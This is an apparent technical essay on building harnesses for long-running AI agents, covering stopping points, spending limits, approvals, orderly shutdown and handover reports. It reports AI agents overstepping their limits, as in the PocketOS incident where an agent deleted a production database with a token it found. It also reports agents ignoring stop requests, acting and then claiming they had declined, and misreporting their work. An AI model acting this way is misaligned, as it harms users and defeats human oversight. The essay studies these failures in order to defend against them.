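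In 20 matching runs, a reminder of the correct count before each message brought the model back within two steps. The reminder came from outside the model, and a harness could supply one from its intent records. Serval didn't show that a single reminder would be enough.

The same experiment tested whether the model could recognise a record that it had already processed, which is close to knowing that Alex has been paid. After step 200, the model missed 4 of 100 repeats when the original was 5 or 40 steps back, but 20 of 80 when the original was 150 steps back. It also mistook 39 of 3,740 new records for old ones, compared with 1 of 3,860 before step 200. On a long list of payments, an agent that made errors like these would pay some people twice and leave others out.

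A record of a completed action helps an agent avoid repeating it, at least while the record is recent. *DeLoop* (2026) examined points at which Qwen3-8B was repeating itself. The model issued the action again 74% of the time when the history noted only that it had proposed the action, but 16.5% of the time when the history included the action being carried out. The rate was lowest immediately after the action, at 4.9%, and rose as the history grew.

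### Why a clean history can mislead the agent

Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced self-conditioning, in which mistakes in the history lead to more mistakes. But in their task, errors existed only in the text. If an agent pays Alex twice, having the harness delete the record of the second payment doesn't recover the $200.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this difference in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, restored the same situation several times, and had another model continue from different versions of the history. They counted how many of the next few values the model got right.

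| What the harness did to the history | Values the next model got right |
|---|---|
| Added a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Added a true note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| Left the history alone, apart from padding | 50% |
| Rewrote the agent's action as if it had saved the correct value | 44% |

The true note and the rewritten action both contain the correct value. The rewritten action also makes the work look finished, which may be why the next model left the error in place. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two versions differ in other ways, such as who appears to have written them.

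A second experiment in AppWorld, the simulation from the Venmo case, varied both whether a database change had happened and whether the agent saw a success or failure message. When the change hadn't happened, agents succeeded at 28% of tasks after a false success message, compared with 45% after a failure message. When it had happened, they succeeded at 49% after a success message and 38% after a false failure message. So when a harness shortens an agent's history, it should check its summary against the current state of the service and note any error that remains.

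### Errors that later actions rest on

The formula *p*ⁿ accounts for how often errors happen but not for how much harm each one does. Suppose the agent has to make eight payments of $200 and misreads the amount once, as $250. If it does this while sending the last payment, the user loses $50. If it does this while drawing up the list, all eight payments are wrong and the user loses $400.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Most of the work therefore came after the mistake and could depend on it, which is a reason to check at the start of a task as well as at the end.

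Their paper describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a particular colleague where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account to that colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent made only two changes outside itself, but it wasted those turns because it believed it had asked the right person.

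*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that type commands on a computer. A command fails early, the agent continues as if it had worked, and its picture of the system becomes less accurate with each step.

### The PocketOS deletion

An error can also become expensive within a few steps. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* and LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* both rely on the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted online, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to that account, the deletion happened like this:

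1. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume on Railway, the company's cloud platform.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to every other operation on Railway, including deletion.
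4. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.
5. It sent one call. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the live data was gone in nine seconds.
6. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the call deleted those as well.

LatestLY explains the fourth step more firmly than the other report, stating that the staging and live systems shared the volume. The agent's statement, which both outlets quote, supports only the weaker claim that the agent never checked whether they did.

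The accounts also describe different stages of the recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. LatestLY describes PocketOS helping customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and emails. Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than the headlines suggest, although customers still lost access to their bookings in the meantime.

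This loss began when the agent guessed wrong about what one command would affect, and the length of the task had little to do with it. People's earlier decisions determined how much damage the guess did. A token limited to web domains would have made the call fail, and if backups had been stored elsewhere, the deletion would have caused only an interruption.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and both outlets prominently feature its "confession". The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it had been given. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it after the event, in answer to an accusing question, in a conversation that already showed how badly things had gone. It would probably have written something similar whatever the cause.

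The rule the agent quoted supports this doubt. The agent treated the deletion as a violation of a rule against destructive commands in Git, a tool for managing versions of code. But it had deleted the volume through Railway, so the rule as quoted didn't cover the action. The model seems to have searched its instructions for something that matched the accusation.

The harness's log would show whether parts of the confession are true, such as whether the agent opened the documentation or looked up which systems used the volume, but not why the model chose to delete anything. Better evidence of the reason would come from restoring the situation just before the deletion and running the agent many times with one thing changed, as Pakhomov and colleagues did with their frozen tasks. For example, if the agent still tried to delete the volume when its instructions included a clear warning about shared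 storage, the lack of a warning would be an unlikely cause.

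## Deciding where an agent must stop

A stopping point is a place or condition at which the agent may issue no further writes until the harness has checked something or a person has answered. A stop before the PocketOS deletion would have cost a few minutes. But an agent that stops before every command leaves most of the work to the user, so the designer has to decide which conditions justify a stop. There are four:

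- The next action is irreversible.
- The outcome of an earlier write is still unknown, and the agent has no safe way to repeat it.
- The observed state differs from what the plan assumed.
- The agent has reached a limit on count, amount, rate or time.

The harness should test for these in code just before it sends each write. The model is poorly suited to this because it often fails to detect its own errors on long tasks, as *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues.

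*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, in which fixed code checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it. The gate sometimes refuses a valid action, but the agent learns of this and can try again, whereas a wrong action that gets through may go unnoticed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that a rule language called AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and added only milliseconds per rule. In a small pilot on question answering, *VReAct* (2026) found that fixed rules made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra model cost.

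### Setting the triggers for eight payments

The inventory of actions already marks payments and emails as irreversible. The harness blocks each one until the user has confirmed the matching row in the payment list. The user confirms all eight rows together before the first payment, so this trigger stops the errand once instead of sixteen times. For most agents, it would rarely fire. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls as irreversible. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that handles money will have a much higher share.

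If Alex's payment times out and the harness can't safely repeat it, the agent only has to stop work on his row. It can continue with the other payments as long as the balance covers them and Alex's $200.

The harness needs a record of what the plan assumed so that it can detect when the state has changed. For each payment, the record includes the recipient's account name, the expected balance and the source of the money. Suppose the user starts with $1,700. After three $200 payments, the balance should be $1,100. If it is $900, the harness stops and reads the payment list, because the service may have executed one of the payments twice without reporting an error. This check comes too late to prevent that duplicate, but it can prevent another when the agent pays the next coworker. A rule that the money must come from the balance would also have stopped the Venmo agent before it charged the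 user's card.

The designer should choose what to compare, because models choose badly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Nakayashiki that agents with a limited number of checks use them on memories that support their existing plan. They check a memory far less often when it states a relevant constraint than when that constraint is removed. An agent on the payments errand might confirm Alex's account name but never recheck the user's instruction not to use the card.

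The remaining trigger is a set of hard limits, which the harness enforces whatever the model proposes.

| Limit | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per person | One | A second payment to Alex |
| Amount per payment | $200 | A payment of $250 after a misreading |
| Number of payments | Eight | A ninth payment to anyone |
| Total amount | $1,600 | Any combination that costs more than the user agreed to |
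| Requests per payment | Four, all with the same key | Endless retries |
| Rate | One new payment every ten seconds | A fault that runs through the whole list before a check can catch it |
| Time | One hour from the user's confirmation | Payments based on an old confirmation |

The limit of one payment per person matters most because it prevents duplicate payments that a limit on the total can allow. Suppose the designer sets only the total of $1,600. The agent pays Alex twice, then pays six other people, and reaches the limit with the last coworker unpaid. The agent has stayed within the total, but two of the eight people have the wrong amount. With the limit per person, the harness refuses the second payment to Alex.

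These limits must count every payment that may have gone through, not only the confirmed ones. If every reply is lost, a limit on confirmed payments never takes effect. The harness should deduct the amount from the allowance before sending the request, and return it only when evidence shows that the payment failed and can't happen later. A retry under the same valid key doesn't reduce the allowance again, but it counts towards the limit on requests.

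The designer can also set one limit outside the harness by giving the agent an account that holds exactly $1,600 and has no card attached. If a bug in the harness lets a duplicate payment through, the last payment fails instead of being charged to the user's card.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012 because its software kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

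1. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. Some old code in the router counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete.
2. Knight stopped using this code in 2003. In 2005, it moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test whether the old code still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag which had once switched on the old code. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
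4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server. The old code ran again, without its counter, and kept sending orders whatever it had already bought or sold.

Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The payments errand would fail in the same way if the intent records showed that Alex had been paid but the payment tool didn't check them.

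The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 per order. A circuit breaker that opens after errors would probably not have helped, because the exchanges were accepting the router's orders.

A limit on each customer order would have caught this earliest. Under that limit, the router could not send the exchanges more shares than the customer asked for. The SEC cites Knight's failure to compare orders entering the router with orders leaving it as an example of the firm's inadequate controls. If that comparison had triggered an automatic halt, it could have stopped the router at the first excess order.

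Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unintended positions, counting purchases and short sales together. At an even pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced $2 million limit would have blocked new orders almost at once. It would have been cruder than a limit for each order, because the account also held positions from other sources.

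Knight had warnings instead. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that showed no limits and couldn't block orders. The router kept trading while staff looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then developed the same fault.

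### How often to check work that can be undone

For reversible work, such as editing files or preparing the payment list, the agent can run for a while between checks and redo whatever turns out to be wrong. A good interval balances the effort spent on checking against the effort wasted on work that rests on an undetected error.

Suppose a check costs as much effort as *V* ordinary steps, and each step has a probability *r* of introducing an error that stays hidden until the next check. The agent checks every *n* steps. Per step, checking costs *V*/*n*. An interval contains an error with a probability of about *rn*, and the agent then redoes all *n* steps. That is *rn* × *n* steps per interval, or *rn* per step. The total extra cost per step is

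cost(*n*) ≈ *V*/*n* + *rn*

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*V*/*n*² + *r*, is zero, which gives

*n* = √(*V*/*r*)

With *V* = 4 and *r* = 0.01, the agent should check every √400 = 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking, per step | Cost of redoing work, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

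Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises this overhead by only a quarter. Because the formula takes a square root, a designer who misjudges the error rate by a factor of four still chooses an interval within a factor of two of the best one. The formula also ignores errors in the repeated work. If the agent has to repeat and recheck an interval until it passes, the total effort per useful step is (*n* + *V*)/(*n*(1 − *r*)ⁿ), which is lowest at 18 steps. Intervals of 18 and 20 steps take almost the same effort.

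Long computer simulations raise a similar question, since a crash destroys all work since the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Young derived an approximate answer in 1974, and Daly refined it to take account of recovery time, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains. If a checkpoint takes time *C* and failures occur on average every *μ*, the best interval is about

*T* ≈ √(2*μC*)

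In the example above, *μ* is 1/*r* = 100 steps and *C* is 4, so the interval is about 28 steps instead of 20. The difference comes from when the error is noticed. A crash is noticed at once and destroys half an interval of work on average, so the work lost per unit of time is *T*/(2*μ*). A hidden error is found only at the next check, when all the work in the interval depends on it or has to be treated as if it did.

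*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) seems to contradict this by finding that Young's formula holds for hidden errors however long they take to detect. But its analysis assumes that the detection delay doesn't depend on how often the system saves its work, so the delay adds a constant loss per error and leaves the best interval unchanged. The agent's own check detects the error, so checking less often makes the delay longer. An agent that saves its files every 28 steps and has a separate monitor for errors would fit the 2013 analysis better. It would need to keep several old copies, since the latest may already contain the error.

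Both formulas assume that the error rate is constant and that the time between errors is much longer than the time a check takes. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) therefore recommends Young's formula only as a starting point for experiments. Agents call for even more caution, because their error rate may change during a task and their checks may miss errors.

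The formula fails altogether when the agent can't redo the work. Repeating steps doesn't undo a wrong payment, so the harness has to check before each payment. The formula also fails when damage grows faster than the number of steps. With a check every five minutes, Knight would still have taken on an average of about $740 million in unwanted positions between checks. Errors that multiply call for a limit on amount or rate, which takes effect however quickly they grow.

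### When to ask a person

Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *A* the cost of asking, including the person's time and any delay. Acting costs *pL* on average. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs *A*. The agent should therefore ask when

*pL* > *A*, or equivalently *p* > *A*/*L*

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes from someone who earns $60 an hour, so *A* is $2. The figures below are invented to show the range.

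| | Sending a reminder that may be a duplicate | Deleting a storage volume that may hold live data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being wrong | 10% | 1% |
| Loss if wrong | $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss from acting | $0.05 | $5,000 |
| Cost of asking | $2 | $2 |
| Decision | Send it | Ask |

Nobody knows these probabilities well, but the decision is often the same for any plausible value. Asking before sending the reminder isn't worthwhile even if it is certainly a duplicate, because the duplicate costs $0.50 and the question costs $2. Asking before the deletion is worthwhile unless the chance of error is below one in 250,000, which no ordinary test could establish. Even 300 test runs without an error don't rule out a 1% error rate, because an agent with that rate would complete all 300 without an error about 5% of the time. Supporting a rate of one in 250,000 to the same standard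 would take roughly 750,000 runs without an error.

The rule gives no clear answer for a $200 payment, where the threshold is 1% and the true error rate could easily be 0.5% or 2%. But either mistake would lose little money. Asking costs $2, while the expected loss from not asking is $1 at a 0.5% error rate and $4 at 2%. An unnecessary question therefore wastes about $1, and failing to ask when the agent should have loses about $2.

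An underestimated loss is more dangerous. The PocketOS agent would have set *L* too low, since it guessed that the deletion affected only a test system. The harness should use the worst loss that one call can cause, as recorded in the inventory, rather than the model's estimate. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, or the user couldn't survive it, the action needs a person's approval whatever the probability. Averages are a better guide for a company that makes thousands of similar decisions than for someone who would lose their only savings.

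### When a check is worth its cost

An automated check may cost less than human review, but it can also be wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for agents that act on stored information, the best decision can change as the possible loss rises, from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without a check.

Suppose the harness has stored an account name for Alex that has a 10% chance of being out of date. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Leaving the payment to the user costs $5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the name is out of date falls to 1.2% if it passes the check and rises to 50% if it fails. The table compares the expected costs for payments of different sizes, assuming that a payment to the wrong account is lost.

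| Payment | Send without checking | Check, and send only if it passes | Leave it to the user | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | $2.10 | $5 | Send |
| $200 | $20.00 | $3.90 | $5 | Check |
| $1,600 | $160.00 | $17.90 | $5 | Leave it to the user |

With these figures, checking is best for payments between about $21 and $310. For the $1,600 payment, a passing check would still leave an expected loss of about $20, so the harness should hand the payment over whatever the check shows, and the $1 spent on checking would be wasted. The study's general principle is that a check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does next.

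Wang and colleagues built this principle into a gate called AMV-Guard. On 640 test cases, each run three times, it cut the average cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information. By the study's measure, neither AMV-Guard nor the fixed policy let any harmful action through, while a policy that ran every available check let them through at a rate of 23.7%. Running more checks therefore didn't guarantee more safety, because safety depends on how the gate weighs the results.

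However, AMV-Guard let only 44% of the proposed actions proceed, and the overall harm rate was still 7%. The test was unusually hazardous, since two-thirds of actions were harmful if the agent always proceeded. In AppWorld, where the researchers could transfer only the core of the method, the saving fell to 21.3%, and slightly fewer tasks succeeded and slightly fewer safe actions went ahead.

### Do models know when to decline?

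A model that reliably declined at the right moments would need fewer triggers in the harness. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out as given, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to carry out, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent scored only if it completed the first task and either declined the second or asked for clarification, so always acting or always refusing scored zero.

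The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more careful when the task would change something, correctly declining in 58.5% of tasks that involved writes and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. This agrees with Li's finding that agents don't take special care with irreversible actions.

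Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of problem, and no model got more than 40% of those pairs right. That is a good reason to have the harness compare the observed state with the plan. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's response in 74% of the failures.

Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing but still sent $500 transfers. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have declined, so a user who read only that claim would have no reason to check whether it had acted.

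Each model in the study attempted each task once, and another language model judged the replies. Newer models have since come out, but they may not be better at declining. In the study, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at declining.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in real use, its coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its pauses, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic notes that the frequency of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked them at the right moments.

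### Approval fatigue

People who face many requests don't always catch the mistake, although the rule for asking assumed they would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

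The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated classifier. Even so, the fall during a session is large enough to matter for design.

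If the person catches a share *c* of errors, asking is worthwhile only when

*cpL* > *A*

For the storage volume, a person who catches 5% of errors reduces the expected loss of $5,000 by $250. That still justifies a $2 question, but it leaves an expected loss of $4,750, so approval alone isn't enough protection. Backups or a token that can't delete live data would reduce the expected loss more. Each unnecessary question takes two minutes and also lowers *c* for the questions that follow.

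Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference is still a reason to show the user a single list of eight payments instead of asking about each one. A list also lets the user spot problems that no individual request would reveal, such as a missing coworker or Alex appearing twice.

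Users may also stop using approvals. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works for a half-hour coding task, but it is little use against eight payments that go out within seconds, unless a rate limit spaces them out.

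Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user, which is a hard limit of the kind described above. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the classifier still misses the other 11%. A general classifier also can't replace an intent record, because a second payment of $200 to Alex looks just like the first, and only the harness's records show that he has already been paid.

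### The case against frequent stops

Checks can cause errors, so adding a stop whenever an action might go wrong is not necessarily safer. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested different times for reviewing a coding agent's next action.

| When the verifier compared alternative actions | Share of steps checked | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% |
| While the agent was fixing the code | 9% | 76.2% |
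| When the agent was finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% |

The differences are small, but checking more steps at fixed intervals brought no benefit to justify the extra work. These checks were used to choose between possible next actions, whereas the square-root formula is about finding errors and redoing work, so the result doesn't refute the formula. It suggests that some moments in a task are much better for a check than others, which a fixed interval doesn't take into account.

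A check can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found this in models that answered questions and then reviewed their own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 1.06 percentage points higher when the models reviewed only 3% of their answers than when they reviewed all of them, and none of the selective reviews changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On common-sense questions, reviewing everything turned about 6% of the answers from right to wrong. An agent on the payments errand would make the same kind of mistake if it doubted a completed payment and sent it again. A read-only check by the harness carries less of this risk, because the harness can compare records without asking the model to reconsider.

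Stopping also has drawbacks beyond the number of questions the user must answer. Seven coworkers may wait for their money while the user decides about Alex, and a task that nobody returns to stays half done. While the agent waits, its idempotency keys may expire and the balance or payment list may change, so a stop meant to resolve one uncertainty can create several others.

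## Stopping and resuming without adding uncertainty

Suppose the agent has paid Bea, Carlos, Farah, Grace and Hugo. It sent Alex's $200 at 12:04:20 and got no reply. It has just sent Dana's payment when the user presses stop at 12:05:00. It hasn't paid Erik or sent any emails. If the harness kills the agent's process at once, the agent never receives the reply about Dana's payment, and two payments are in doubt instead of one.

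An orderly stop has six steps:

1. Start no new writes, including retries that are waiting out their backoff.
2. Let requests in flight finish, up to a time limit, and mark the rest as unknown.
3. Finish or undo the smallest piece of work that would do harm if left open.
4. Save the latest results and the reason for the stop in the intent records.
5. Release the locks that the task no longer needs.
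6. Report.

In the example, Dana's confirmation arrives at 12:05:02, and only Alex's payment remains unknown.

### Making the stop hold

The harness has to carry out the first step, because a model may keep going when asked to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted agents in the middle of a harmless server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept going in all 40 trials, including 20 in which they acknowledged the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. In a separate test with six models, asking the model to stop worked in 23% of runs, while having the harness end the loop worked in all 120. These are mostly older models, and newer ones may comply more often, but a stop enforced in code doesn't depend on the model complying.

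The harness should also check for a stop before every tool start and every request to the model. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), checking only once per step takes little compute but can let a tool start after the stop. After a stop, the harness should withdraw any open requests for approval, so that the user can't click an old message and approve a payment requested before the stop. A stop during a retry wait needs particular care, because the harness described in that paper treats it as a failure, and in a payment tool a failure might set off another attempt.

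Cancelling a call doesn't show that it had no effect. *Airlock* (2026), which compares several agent frameworks, reports that CrewAI has no stop command and that OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't stop synchronous tools, which hold up the program until they return. In A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, a cancellation may fail. Withdrawing the agent's permission to pay may not stop a payment either. Zhu and colleagues explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that some services check permission when they accept a request and others when they execute it. If permission is withdrawn after a payment request is accepted, only a service that checks at execution would refuse the payment.

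*Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets out what an operator can reasonably expect: nothing that needs approval runs during a pause, a rejected action never runs, a resumed action takes effect at most once, and nothing takes effect after the caller has seen the stop. The frameworks tested in the paper did not meet these expectations, partly because tools in separate threads kept running after a cancellation. For Alex's payment, even a perfect harness can meet the last expectation only by waiting until the payment can no longer take effect before it reports the stop. It should display "stopping" until then and "stopped" afterward. If the payment service doesn't publish a limit on how long a request can remain in flight, the harness should display "stopped, one payment unresolved".

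### Leaving nothing harmful open

The third step is an exception to the first, because finishing something usually requires a write. Munirathinam's proposed standard for stop messages makes the same exception, but allows an agent only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state behind. The designer should list the permitted steps beforehand, so that the model can't treat the rest of its task as one of them.

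An agent stopped while replacing a service's configuration may have removed the old configuration without activating the new one. The harness should then activate the new one or restore the old one. Stopping partway through eight separate payments leaves nothing half-finished in this way. If the agent had instead placed eight holds on the user's money, the harness would cancel the unconfirmed ones. A write made during the stop can also time out, and its outcome is then unknown too.

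The harness saves its records before it releases any locks, because another agent may be waiting to use the same account. If it released the lock first, that agent could start from records that don't yet show Dana's payment.

Alex's row stays blocked, and $200 of the balance stays reserved for him. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar rule to permissions that a service reserves for a database change. The service releases a reservation only on proof that the change can no longer happen, never because of a timeout. The paper accepts that a reservation may therefore remain indefinitely, which is inconvenient but safe.

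### The handover report

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the requests sent, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the permitted next actions and the resources used. For the payments errand, the handover needs five entries. The example assumes a payment app with no idempotency keys, where a request can stay in flight for up to 90 seconds and a completed payment can take up to two minutes to become visible. The user started with $1,700.

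| Entry | Report at 12:05:05 |
|---|---|
| Done, with evidence | $200 each to Bea, Carlos, Dana, Farah, Grace and Hugo; six confirmation numbers attached |
| Not done | $200 to Erik and all eight emails; the harness never sent them |
| Unknown | $200 to Alex, sent at 12:04:20, no reply |
| What may still take effect, and by when | Alex's payment, until 12:05:50; the list will show it by 12:07:50; $200 of the balance is reserved for it |
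| Question | May the agent pay Erik, pay Alex again if the list still shows no payment to him at 12:07:50, and then send the emails? |

The report should also state what happens without an answer: the agent sends nothing more, and the request for approval expires at 13:00.

The user has to be able to answer the question. If the app published no in-flight bound, the fourth entry would read "Alex's payment, at any time", and the user, who sees the same payment list, couldn't tell whether the payment had gone through. But the user can decide how much risk to take, so the harness could ask whether to leave Alex unpaid until the payment company confirms what happened, or to pay him again and accept that he may end up with $400.

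The harness should fill in these entries from its intent records and the service's replies. A summary by the model is less reliable. Models often report unfinished or duplicated work as complete, and they can also omit a request to stop. In 20 of Munirathinam's trials, the request appeared in the output of a command, and no agent mentioned it in its final message.

Under He and Yu's rule for such records, the agent's belief that it has placed an order stays tentative until the database holds a receipt, and if the reply is lost, the status becomes "outcome unknown". On the errand, Dana's row changes to "paid" when her confirmation arrives, not when the model decides to pay her.

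If the model writes a covering note, the harness has to tell it precisely what happened to each call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests one message for a call that did not run, like Erik's payment, and another for a call that did not finish, like Alex's. Without these messages, the model has to guess and may describe both payments as failed.

### When nobody answers

While the harness waits for an answer, it can still read data. At 12:07:50 it checks the payment list and finds that Alex's $200 went through at 12:05:31. It moves Alex's payment to "done" and now asks only whether the agent may pay Erik and send the emails.

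If the user doesn't reply, the harness should send nothing more. Silence may mean that the user agrees, hasn't seen the message or never received it, and the harness can't distinguish these cases, just as it can't determine whether a payment went through after the payment service times out. Waiting delays Erik's money if the user would have said yes, but sending it costs $200 that only Erik can give back if the user would have said no. A timer that runs out should therefore never approve an irreversible step.

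If nobody answers a request for approval, the harness can take a harmless action, such as sending a reminder after 20 minutes, asking a second person whom the user has named, or canceling unconfirmed holds after an hour. When the request expires, the harness should withdraw it, so that a click two days later doesn't send a payment nobody is expecting.

Waiting can also do lasting harm, for example when the agent has to pay the rent by midnight. In such cases, the designer should have the harness ask before the task starts: "If you can't be reached by 11 p.m., may the agent pay $1,200 to the landlord?" If the user says yes, the agent has approval to pay in that case, and the user's later silence doesn't change that.

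There is little evidence on how agents cope with unanswered questions. Li's simulated operator always replied within 15 minutes, while Zhu and colleagues recorded the cost of a handover without simulating a reply. They report handovers separately from completed tasks. A real harness should do the same, because otherwise a designer could raise its completion rate by handing over every difficult case.

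### When an approval no longer fits

The user says yes to the shorter question at 12:10, but the laptop running the harness goes to sleep before the agent acts. At 12:30 the user notices on a phone that Erik still hasn't been paid, and sends him $200. The laptop wakes at 12:45. If the harness acts on the stored approval, Erik gets $400 in total. The harness's limit of one payment per person doesn't prevent this, because the harness didn't send the first payment.

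To prevent this, the harness stores each approval with the exact request and the facts that justified it, then compares them with the current state just before sending the payment.

| Stored with the approval | At 12:10 | At 12:45 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, amount and purpose | Erik, $200, dinner | The same | Yes |
| Payments to Erik since the errand began | None | $200 at 12:30 | No |
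| Available balance of at least $200 | $300 | $100 | No |
| Expiry | 13:00 | 13:00 | Yes |

Two facts have changed, so the approval no longer counts and the harness asks again.

Some widely used software omits this check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested the approval step in LangChain, a framework for building agents. This step shows the reviewer the state at the time the model requests a write, then executes the write after approval without checking whether the state has changed. In tests where something relevant changed in between, all 28 writes went ahead without a valid approval. An added check refused all 28. A better model wouldn't have prevented these writes, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

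An agent can also invalidate an approval through its own actions. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a reviewer approved two changes to a support ticket at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date, but LangChain executed the second change anyway.

Binding an approval to the state of the whole account, so that any change cancels it, is safe but too strict. Paying Alex would cancel the approval to pay Erik, as would a friend's $20 transfer to the user. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, such broad binding caused refusals over fields the agent had never read. Binding each approval only to the facts that mattered for it allowed all nine harmless cases that a service-wide counter had refused.

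The harness must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose the user approves a payment to Erik's old account, then approves one to his new account, then withdraws the second approval. If the harness checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval names the current account, both checks pass, even though the only live approval is for the old account.

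### How a sealed approval works, and what it costs

He and Yu build these comparisons into the database change itself. Their software records everything the agent was shown, including data, documents, rules and permissions, and seals it together with the proposed change. When the agent submits the change, the software locks the relevant records and compares their current values with the sealed ones. If the check passes, it makes the change and writes a receipt in one transaction before releasing the locks, so nobody who respects the locks can alter the records between the check and the change.

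In strict mode, the software refuses the change if anything the agent relied on is different. In compatible mode, it applies a rule to all the current values and may still allow the change. The rule has to consider the values together because differences that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. If the balance is $300, a new charge of $60 or $70 alone still leaves enough for Erik, but both charges leave only $170, which isn't enough.

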